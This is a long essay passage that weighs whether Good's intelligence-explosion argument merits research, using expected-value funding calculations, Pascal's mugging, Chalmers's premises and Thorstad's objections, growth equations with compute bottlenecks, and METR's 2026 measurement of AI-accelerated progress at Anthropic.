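
The philosopher Adrian Currie judges a speculation by what it does for inquiry. Max Dresow, in an essay on speculation about the Earth's past, builds on Currie's work and distinguishes three kinds. Productive speculation opens up new ways of getting evidence. Idle speculation doesn't advance inquiry. Egregious speculation hinders it, for example by misrepresenting the facts or reinforcing untested assumptions.

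Since people may learn only later which kind they were dealing with, Dresow looked at how palaeontologists had received three outlandish ideas.

- In 2011 Mark McMenamin proposed that a giant "kraken", a relative of squid and octopuses, had arranged the bones of marine reptiles in Nevada into a portrait of itself. Most of his colleagues saw an ordinary bone bed. The idea gave them nothing to do except search for remains of the kraken.
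- The Nemesis hypothesis blamed an unseen star for mass extinctions at regular intervals. Some scientists took it seriously because an unusually large set of fossil data suggested that the intervals were real, and nobody knew of a cause on Earth that could produce them.
- Adolf Seilacher argued that nearly all the puzzling Ediacaran fossils, which are older than most known animals, shared a single body plan. Few of his colleagues accepted the whole idea, but it led them to re-examine almost everything they thought about these organisms.

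Dresow thinks a scientific community is more tolerant of a bold idea when it suggests many lines of research or would explain something that clearly needs explaining. He admits that reputation probably explains a fair amount of the difference in how ideas are received. Seilacher and the scientists behind the extinction data were leading figures in their field, while McMenamin was less prominent. Colleagues' reactions to a speculation are therefore an imperfect guide to whether it merits work.

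### Good's argument in 1965, 2008 and 2026

These accounts suggest four practical questions about an untested argument:

- Does it state a mechanism, so that people know what to look for?
- Could further work change a reasonable person's mind, in either direction?
- What would the work cost, including any harm it might do?
- What else could people do with the same money and time?

In 1965 Good described a mechanism, in which better machines design still better ones, but he gave no rates. Little work could have changed anyone's mind about his conclusion, because no computer could do AI research and so nobody could measure how much one generation of machines would speed up work on the next. A mathematician could still have worked out on paper what different rates would imply. The argument therefore merited some attention from a few theorists, but a large research programme would have had nothing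 to study.

By 2008 the argument had become more specific. That year Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a single AI project could improve itself until it far surpassed the rest of the world. People could compare such scenarios with the history of computing and economic growth, but no amount of spending could have settled the question then, because there were still no AI systems doing AI research to observe. The earliest example that Ord cites dates from 2016. Studying the question cost a few salaries, and since few people were doing it, Peirce's rule favoured paying for some more.

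In 2026, much more of the research can change people's minds. If METR repeats its measurement with later generations of AI, the results will show whether the gains are growing or shrinking. Conitzer's small test took little more than a prompt. A trial in which some of a company's teams worked without AI tools would reduce the company's output somewhat. Fischer points out that an experiment is more valuable when it answers several questions at once, as these would. Anyone who has to plan for AI needs to know how fast it is improving, whether or not an intelligence explosion happens.

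The case for pursuing Good's argument is much stronger than it was in 1965, although the few lines in which he made it have not changed. That is a reason for a few AI researchers to work on it, though most may be more useful elsewhere. Funders also have to compare this work with making today's AI systems more secure, which would help even if those systems never improve themselves.

### A calculation for a claim that is probably false

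Suppose a foundation gives the explosion claim a 2 per cent chance of being true. A research team offers to study the early signs of an explosion for 10 million dollars. If the claim is true, the foundation thinks the study has a 30 per cent chance of leading people to prevent a loss of 5 billion dollars. If the claim is false, the study will prevent no loss.

expected benefit = 0.02 × 0.30 × 5 billion dollars = 30 million dollars

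This is three times the cost, so the study is worth funding even though the foundation is 98 per cent sure that the claim is false. The foundation should still expect the study not to prevent the loss, because the chance that it does is only 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.6 per cent.

The figures are invented, but the calculation shows which of them matter. The study breaks even at a credence of about 0.67 per cent, so the foundation could have overestimated the credence by a factor of nearly three and still be right to pay for the study. If the chance that the study helps were 5 per cent instead of 30, the expected benefit would be 5 million dollars, half the study's cost. Sceptics and believers tend to argue about the credence, but the chance that anyone would act on the study's findings can matter just as much.

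The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which people who urge research on improbable dangers often forget. Nyrup's formula includes them as the chance of accepting a falsehood. Suppose that if the claim is false, there is a 5 per cent chance that the study wrongly supports it and people spend a billion dollars on needless precautions. That adds an expected cost of 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 billion, or 49 million dollars, and the study is no longer worth funding. With a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the added cost is just under 10 million dollars and the study is still worth funding.

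A study may be worth funding on its own but still be a worse choice than another. Duerr and Fischer distinguish whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from whether it is more worth pursuing than the alternatives. If another team could use the same 10 million dollars to produce an expected benefit of 60 million, a foundation that can afford only one project should choose that team.

### Pascal's mugging

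The same kind of multiplication can also lead to absurd advice. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. Yudkowsky wrote the number in a notation by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which 3^^3 means 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is an exponent tower of that many threes.

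On some theories of rational belief, each extra binary digit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its probability. Adding one more arrow to the stranger's threat takes only a few digits, so the threat's probability falls by a modest factor while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger one. The stranger can therefore always name a threat whose expected harm outweighs the loss of five dollars.

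Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) turned the story into a dialogue between a mugger and the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who had argued that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven makes it worth believing in God. The mugger claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. Pascal hands it over because, even with one chance in a quadrillion that the claim is true, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average. The mugger insists that his powers are "strictly finite", so ruling out infinite rewards would not have changed the outcome.

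Almost everyone agrees that he should have kept the wallet, but they disagree about why. One explanation is that some probabilities are too small to count. The post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends this view, though it notes that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A fixed cut-off also handles small risks badly when they add up. If each item has a one-in-a-billion risk of a fatal fault, a manufacturer who ignores that risk and sells ten billion items should expect about ten deaths.

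Others put an upper limit on how good or bad any outcome can be, so that at some point the mugger has nothing more to offer. But close to the limit, saving another billion people then counts for almost nothing.

Hanson suggested a penalty on the probability itself. If a story puts one person in a position to decide the fate of N others, he would divide its probability by roughly N, because very few people can be in such a position. The probability of a threat then falls in proportion to the number of people at stake. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people dismiss such a story even when there is good evidence for it.

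*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. This is the most useful reply for anyone weighing claims about AI. When a calculation rests on a one-in-a-quadrillion chance, an error somewhere in the reasoning is far more likely than the outcome itself. Pascal has no better reason to believe that the mugger will reward him for paying than that some other magician will reward him for refusing.

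If the foundation's credence were one in a billion instead of 2 per cent, the expected benefit of the study would fall from 30 million dollars to 1.50 dollars. The loss would have to be about 33 quadrillion dollars, some three hundred times the world's annual economic output, to justify the study. Anyone who wanted the money would have to invent stakes of that size, as the mugger does. With a credence of 2 per cent, the foundation can estimate the loss without considering how sceptical it is. Stakes that rise whenever a listener expresses doubt are a reason to suspect a mugging.

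A credence of 2 per cent can also respond to evidence. Early results from the study might raise it to 10 per cent or lower it to a tenth of a per cent, and either change would affect what the foundation should do next. Nobody has comparable evidence for telling one in a billion from one in a trillion. A funder who backed many such studies could also expect some to succeed. Funding 500 independent ones would cost 5 billion dollars and avert about three losses on average, saving 15 billion, with about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. If the credence in each claim were one in a billion, the funder would almost certainly never see a success.

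A claim can have a respectable credence and still be used in a Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), a mugger in a pub asks for a pint of beer, using plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences about how everyday actions might affect it. Here the tiny probability is the chance that the pint makes any difference to humanity. Similarly, someone who gives the explosion claim 2 per cent, or even 50 per cent, may be told that a small donation is worth making because it has one chance in a trillion of saving everyone who will ever live. The donor can take the claim seriously and still ask what evidence there is that the donation would change anything.

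## Taking an informal argument apart

Although we can't test Good's conclusion before the event, we can write out the steps that lead to it and look for the weakest. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) lays out the argument as numbered premises for this purpose. An opponent then has to say which premise is false, and readers can judge how plausible that objection is.

### The argument in numbered premises

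The philosopher David Chalmers uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. People will build AI before long, unless a defeater stops them.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
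3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So AI++ will eventually arrive, unless a defeater gets in the way.

He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claims much less than most people who forecast a singularity. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. He does not count every possible obstacle as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

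He gives two main reasons for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

Premise 2 depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because a more accurate simulation is not more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, since people can improve the learning algorithm or let it run for longer.

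Premise 3 is Good's own argument. If every machine can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed amount, enough successors will reach any level of intelligence. Whether every machine can do this depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If the thesis holds, each later generation also gains at least 10 per cent, and after 49 generations intelligence has risen more than a hundredfold. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail, with a gain of 10 per cent leading to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it started.

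Chalmers thought denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument, but few people tried. In his reply to 26 commentaries, also called *The Singularity*, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on it.

He also offered weaker versions that are easier to defend. The thesis need only hold for one type of machine over perhaps a hundred steps, not for all possible machines forever. The ability that grows could be programming rather than intelligence, if better programmers can build systems that program better still. But then someone has to show that other abilities would grow along with it, since a machine could become a superb programmer without getting any better at settling a war.

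The choice of scale causes more trouble, because the thesis can be true on one scale and false on another. If successive machines score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, each scores ten times as high as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers accepts that the thesis depends on the scale and asks for one that fits our ordinary sense of how intelligent things are. That helps when comparing people, but we have little sense of how far apart two machines are when both are far more intelligent than any human.

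### Objections, premise by premise

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He therefore does not dispute premise 1 and directs nearly all his objections at premise 3.

Thorstad first challenges Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which is thin. Chalmers had argued that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the first years of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers.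 Both criticisms are correct. Chalmers could answer the second by talking only about design ability, but he would then need to show that Turing's was only slightly above average, and the fact that Turing designed a computer suggests otherwise.

Thorstad's best argument against the thesis itself is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily fooled fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. In line with Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of the research behind that growth fell by a factor of eighteen.

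The chip example can also support the other side. Chips kept improving at the same rate because companies added enough researchers and funding to offset the fall in research productivity. In an intelligence explosion, AI would supply the extra researchers. Thorstad is right that even a slow fall in productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. But growth in the number of AI researchers compounds too, so the outcome depends on which is faster.

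His argument about bottlenecks applies to premise 3 and to the words "soon after". If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth stays the same, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and repeatedly identifies one bottleneck, the need for a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Training on self-generated material works in mathematics and programming, where a system can check the answers, but less well where it cannot.

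A bottleneck of this kind would prevent an explosion while it lasted but still allow a great deal of acceleration. Ord notes that if AI research went ten times faster and never sped up again, people would see a decade of ordinary progress every year.

Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and they overheat if they use too much energy. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but sees no reason why evolution should have stopped close to them when it produced the human brain. Thorstad doesn't show that the limits lie below AI++, which he would have to do to refute premise 3. His case against a fast timetable is stronger, since mines, power stations and chip factories take years to build.

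Thorstad also objects to inferring growth in intelligence from growth in computing power. This objection does not affect Chalmers, who distrusted forecasts based on computer hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

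The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look. Players in these games are usually rated by Elo, and Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in the rating is an exponential rise in the odds. This reply does not work for weather prediction, where nobody has shown that steady gains on the usual measures represent exponential progress.

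Thorstad's most general objection is that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, meaning that a claim with a low starting probability needs strong evidence to become credible. This follows from Bayes' rule, but how much it matters depends on which claim is meant. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Chalmers allows decades for the step from AI+ to AI++. Thorstad calculates that doubling every two years would raise intelligence a thousandfold in twenty years. He thinks this is often too slow to count as an explosion, but it might well be fast enough for premise 3. A reader can therefore agree with Thorstad about Bostrom's timetable and still consider Chalmers's conclusion fairly likely.

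### From words to an equation

Chalmers expects better machines to be better designers, and Thorstad expects the remaining ideas to be harder to find. Both can be right, so it helps to put the two effects into one equation. Economists have had a suitable one since 1995, when Charles Jones used it to describe technological progress in general. For AI it reads

Ȧ/A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of AI software, which can be thought of as how much useful work the software gets out of a given computer. Ȧ is how much A increases per unit of time, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate. L is the amount of research labour, and θ sets the overall pace.

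The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.52 times as fast (2^0.6). The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and nothing else changes, doubling A multiplies the growth rate by about 0.71 (2^(−0.5)).

With a fixed number of human researchers, L stays the same and growth slows down as A rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on them, so L rises in proportion to A. If θ also absorbs the constant of proportionality, the equation becomes

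Ȧ/A = θ × A^(λ−β)

Every doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the additional researchers multiply it by 1.52 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.71, for a combined factor of about 1.07. Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1. If λ/β is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential.

The following cases all have β at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes one year.

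| λ | λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | First ten doublings | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | about 7% longer | 13.9 years | no limit |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | about 7% shorter | 7.5 years | about 15 years |
| 1 | 2 | about 29% shorter | 3.3 years | about 3.4 years |

Each total in the last column is the sum of a geometric series. With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before, so the total is 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 years. With λ at 1, the factor is 0.707 and the total is about 3.4 years.

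With λ at 0.4, software still becomes about a thousand times more efficient in fourteen years, but each doubling is slower than the last. A modest increase in λ, to 0.6, produces an explosion instead. Ord warns that real measurements are rough and noisy, so if the true values are close to the threshold, it is extremely hard to tell which side they are on.

### Why the curve runs to infinity

When λ/β is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and A becomes infinite at the end of it. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. With λ at 1, the twentieth doubling would take 12 hours and the fortieth would take 43 seconds. Researchers would have to think of an improvement, build it, test it and deploy it within those 43 seconds, and they would have even less time for the next one.

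A becomes infinite in the equation because each improvement speeds up the research immediately. In reality every round of improvement takes some time, and Ord showed that A can become infinite only if that time shrinks towards zero. If a round has a minimum length, A can still grow faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite.

The equation also has no upper limit on A, and it keeps λ and β constant. Thorstad gives an example of how such assumptions can fail. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 extended the trend to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead. The model fitted the past well but left out whatever would later make people have fewer children.

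Ord thinks a plausible course for AI would begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth would then speed up as machines took over more of the work and each round became shorter. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again but much faster, and finally it would level off. On this view, the equation could describe the acceleration quite well even though its end point is impossible.

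A ratio above 1 does not mean that an explosion would come soon either. The ratio determines whether each doubling is shorter than the last, but not how long the first one takes. If λ/β is 1.2 and the first doubling takes ten years, the whole series takes about 150 years. If λ/β is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about a thousand times more efficient in 14 months, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. To work out how long it had to prepare, a government would need to know the length of the first doubling as well as the ratio. It would also need to know when AI will be able to do all the research, because L rises in proportion to A only from then on.

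### The compute bottleneck

So far the equation treats labour as the only thing that AI research needs, but researchers also need computers to run experiments. In a bakery with four ovens, a few more bakers may bake more bread by planning better, but a hundred more will mostly wait for an oven. If AI research is like this, millions of AI researchers on a fixed number of computers would soon have nothing useful to do.

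In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarce input limits output. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each case implies for an intelligence explosion when the supply of computers is fixed.

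If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion still requires λ to be greater than β, because researchers can replace experiments with thought, for instance by choosing them more carefully or making them smaller. If the elasticity is below 1, total research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are, and an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

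The elasticity estimate uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. It is based on how the companies changed their mix of staff and computing power as relative prices changed. Computing power became much cheaper compared with wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which suggests that computing power and labour can easily replace each other.

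Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, counting experiments close to the size of the best current model instead of raw computing power. Each such experiment required more and more computing power as AI models grew over those years. This time they got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. So the same data suggest that an explosion is possible if progress depends on raw computing power, but unlikely if it depends on large experiments.

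The data can't show which of these is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company spent on research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company spent on training its models, a proportion the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. They admit that the estimate based on experiments could be "badly wrong" if the proportion changed.

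Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves experiments out and asks what AI labour consists of. In the standard equation, labour is a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work a given computer does on those tasks.

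In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI still can't do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the population of AI researchers does not grow.

He expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1. For efficiency, the return is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, which corresponds to λ/β in the simpler equation. For capability, it is the number of times the ceiling on research doubles. That ceiling is what researchers could achieve with unlimited computing power while humans still had to do the remaining tasks. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability.

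All six inputs to these estimates are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from ranges that span the published evidence. In 49 per cent of them, both returns were above 1. He says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident in the finding that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the combinations.

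Even together, these two papers don't settle the explosion claim. Both of Tadepalli's conditions could hold without an explosion if research needs large experiments that thought can't replace.

### Which abstractions to trust

Some people would object to using an economist's equation for AI. When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated an intelligence explosion in 2008, they disagreed about whether to use such methods as much as they disagreed about AI.

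Hanson thought it was far too easy to invent a new concept and tell a convincing story with it. He wanted people to test their abstractions on familiar cases, where data is plentiful, and apply only those that pass to unfamiliar ones. Economists had tested many ideas about growth and innovation this way, but nobody had tested the idea that recursion changes everything. Hanson himself reasoned from earlier changes in the pace of economic growth.

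Yudkowsky replied that in all the familiar cases, human brains did the research and stayed about the same however much the tools improved, whereas self-improving AI would improve the researcher too. Many theories can fit such a record equally well but make completely different predictions about what happens once the researchers themselves improve. So he argued from the mechanism, asking what causes what and which causes would be new. He used this method to draw only rough conclusions, such as that progress would become much faster, and did not predict dates.

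Hanson and Yudkowsky had each identified a real danger. People following Hanson's rule could miss the first example of anything whose parts combine in a new way. Someone using Yudkowsky's method can leave out an important cause and never find out, because there is no earlier case to check against.

Yudkowsky liked to compare an intelligence explosion to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started up in Chicago in 1942. The physicists predicted its self-sustaining chain reaction from the mechanism, though nobody had ever seen one in a reactor. But Fermi had first used measurements on smaller piles of uranium and graphite to work out how large the reactor had to be. The example shows that reasoning from a mechanism can work without a precedent, and that it works best when someone has tested the parts, which is close to what Hanson asked for.

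The growth equation combines the two approaches. The exponents λ and β come from studies of chips, crops and other technologies, so Hanson could accept them as tested abstractions. The assumption that L rises in proportion to A comes from the mechanism of self-improvement and can't be tested on any earlier technology. Someone who accepts the exponents for earlier technologies can still doubt that they would have the same values when the researchers are machines.

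### Combining uncertain premises

People who give each premise of an argument a probability and then combine the probabilities can go wrong in two opposite ways. Tadepalli's efficiency condition held in 56 per cent of the combinations and his capability condition in 85 per cent. If we treat these percentages as probabilities for the sake of the example, they illustrate both mistakes.

Both conditions held together in only 49 per cent of the combinations, although each figure is above 50 per cent. Someone who checks the conditions one at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that an explosion is more likely than not. The gap becomes much larger with more conditions. If an explosion required five independent conditions, each with a probability of 56 per cent, its probability would be 0.56 to the fifth power, or about 5.5 per cent. Detailed scenarios of the future are often misleading for this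 reason, since each added detail makes them easier to imagine but less likely to come true.

The opposite mistake is to multiply the probabilities as if the conditions were independent. Multiplying 0.56 by 0.85 gives 47.6 per cent, slightly less than the 49 per cent that Tadepalli found. The figures differ because both returns are higher if research effort has grown slowly, so the conditions tend to hold together. Here the link is weak and the error is small. But if the five conditions in the longer example all depended on a single fact, they would all hold or all fail. The probability that all five hold would then be 56 per cent, about ten times what multiplication gives.

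The correct method is to estimate how probable each step is if the earlier ones have come true. Tadepalli's capability condition held in about 88 per cent of the combinations in which his efficiency condition held, so the correct answer is 0.56 × 0.88, or 49 per cent. Likewise, if people reach AI by machine learning, which is probably extendible, Chalmers's premise 2 is more likely than it seemed when nobody knew how they would get there.

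Multiplying the steps also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Tadepalli does not model an explosion driven by AI systems with better research judgement than any human, and he keeps the number of computers fixed. If some other route has a 10 per cent chance of working in the 51 per cent of cases where his two conditions don't both hold, the total rises from 49 to about 54 per cent.

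Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists many stages that must all go a certain way, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies them and gets a very small number. His usual example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican nominee and put Trump's chances at about 2 per cent. People seldom give any stage a probability as high as 98 per cent, even when that would be accurate, so almost any outcome looks improbable once they divide it into enough stages.

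A sceptic can make a similar mistake by counting objections as if they were independent. Thorstad uses Moore's law to argue that ideas become harder to find, that physical limits stop growth and that intelligence lags behind computing power. All three objections rest partly on the history of the chip industry. If that history turned out to be a poor guide to AI software, all three would become weaker, so a reader should not multiply by a separate likelihood ratio for each.

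### What formalising adds

People can agree in words that better machines design better machines and that ideas become harder to find, and then have no way to take the argument further. With the equation, they can see that they disagree about whether λ is greater than β. They can also derive results that would be hard to guess without it. For example, software can improve a thousandfold in little over a year while its growth is slowing.

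A model can also help people such as funders decide what to measure, which Good's informal argument can't do. Tadepalli calculated how much knowing each of his inputs exactly would reduce the uncertainty about an explosion. Knowing the rate at which efficiency improves would reduce it by 45 per cent, while knowing the other five together would reduce it by only 24 per cent.

But much of the formal version restates the old argument in new notation. Using β for the difficulty of finding ideas does not measure that difficulty, and no evidence supports the 0.5 in the worked cases. Chalmers's proportionality thesis reappears almost unchanged as the assumption that λ/β stays at 1 or above while A rises many times over. The reasons for doubting the thesis still apply, as does Thorstad's complaint about Turing, since a ratio estimated from today's AI research also describes only one part of the curve.

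The form of the equation is another easily overlooked assumption. Ord considers a version in which the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of A. Growth then speeds up for ever without reaching infinity in a finite time. The two versions can look much alike over the observed range, so he concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form. Such measurements can still be evidence for or against one. According to Tadepalli, published central estimates of the returns to AI software and similar research lie between 0.8 and 4, on both sides of the threshold.

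## Indirect tests: what can be measured before the event

We can't judge from the growth equation alone whether to expect an explosion, but believers and sceptics also disagree about the near future. If each side writes down what it expects to see within a year and then checks what happened, people can test parts of a claim before they can test all of it.

### Writing the predictions down first

Most of the dispute about AI's effect on the pace of AI research comes down to three hypotheses.

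- **No loop.** AI does much of the work, but progress is no faster than it would have been without it.
- **A fading loop.** AI speeds up progress, but each round of improvement brings a smaller further gain, so the speed-up levels off.
- **A self-sustaining loop.** Each round brings a further gain at least as large as the last, so progress keeps getting faster until something outside the loop stops it.

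The explosion claim requires a self-sustaining loop that also runs fast enough, and for long enough, to take AI far beyond human ability.

To make a useful prediction, a forecaster states a quantity, a date, who will measure it and what result would count against the hypothesis. Drug researchers register a trial's main outcome before the trial begins, because otherwise they could measure twenty things and report the one that came out well. AI forecasters have just as many measures to choose from, including lines of code, test scores, revenue and staff surveys, so after the event a believer can pick whichever rose fastest and a sceptic whichever stayed flat.

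The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. When METR reported a speed-up of about twofold in November, readers could see that his figure was probably too low. Thezvi wrote that METR's result had not surprised him, which may be true, but readers could check this only against a figure published beforehand.

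Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the author commits to expecting powerful AI much sooner if Mythos, an Anthropic model, really had that effect. The author could still avoid updating by rejecting any survey that reports a fourfold gain, but makes this harder by asking for details that would make such a survey more credible, including the exact question, how long people spent answering it and what the company's senior staff believe.

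Writing predictions down also makes it easier to notice when someone breaks a rule of probability. If one result would raise a credence, its absence must lower it. Today's credence is already the average of the credences a person might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

Suppose a woman gives the explosion claim a 20 per cent chance and would raise this to 30 per cent if the measured pace of research doubled. If she thinks a doubling has an even chance, then finding none must lower her credence to 10 per cent. If she gives a doubling only one chance in four, finding none lowers her credence to about 17 per cent, a smaller drop because she already thought that result likely. A believer breaks the rule by saying that a doubling would show the explosion has begun, while no doubling would only show that it is early. A sceptic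 also breaks it by treating an unchanged pace as strong evidence against the explosion but dismissing a doubling as a quirk of the tests.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside test of this kind so far. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. The staff held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on test scores, training, headcount, code and spending on AI agents.

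The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress on these tests in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

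The result depends partly on unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's technical document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Even thezvi, who thinks an explosion may be close, accepts that the public models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace.

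The figure also depends on how METR analyses the data. According to Bot Mutiny, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

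A faster pace is evidence for the acceleration claim only if AI caused it. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

On METR's figures, AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is less than the headline figure. The 80 per cent is AI's share of the increase in speed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of it. Without AI, progress would be about 1.18 times as fast as before. The acceleration claim compares the actual pace with the pace without AI, and 1.9 divided by 1.18 is about 1.6.

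Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls on the company's chat system, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that if a team speeds up only its slowest step, the next slowest step still limits it. The lower and higher estimates could both be right. If AI makes half of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes 1.85 times as fast.

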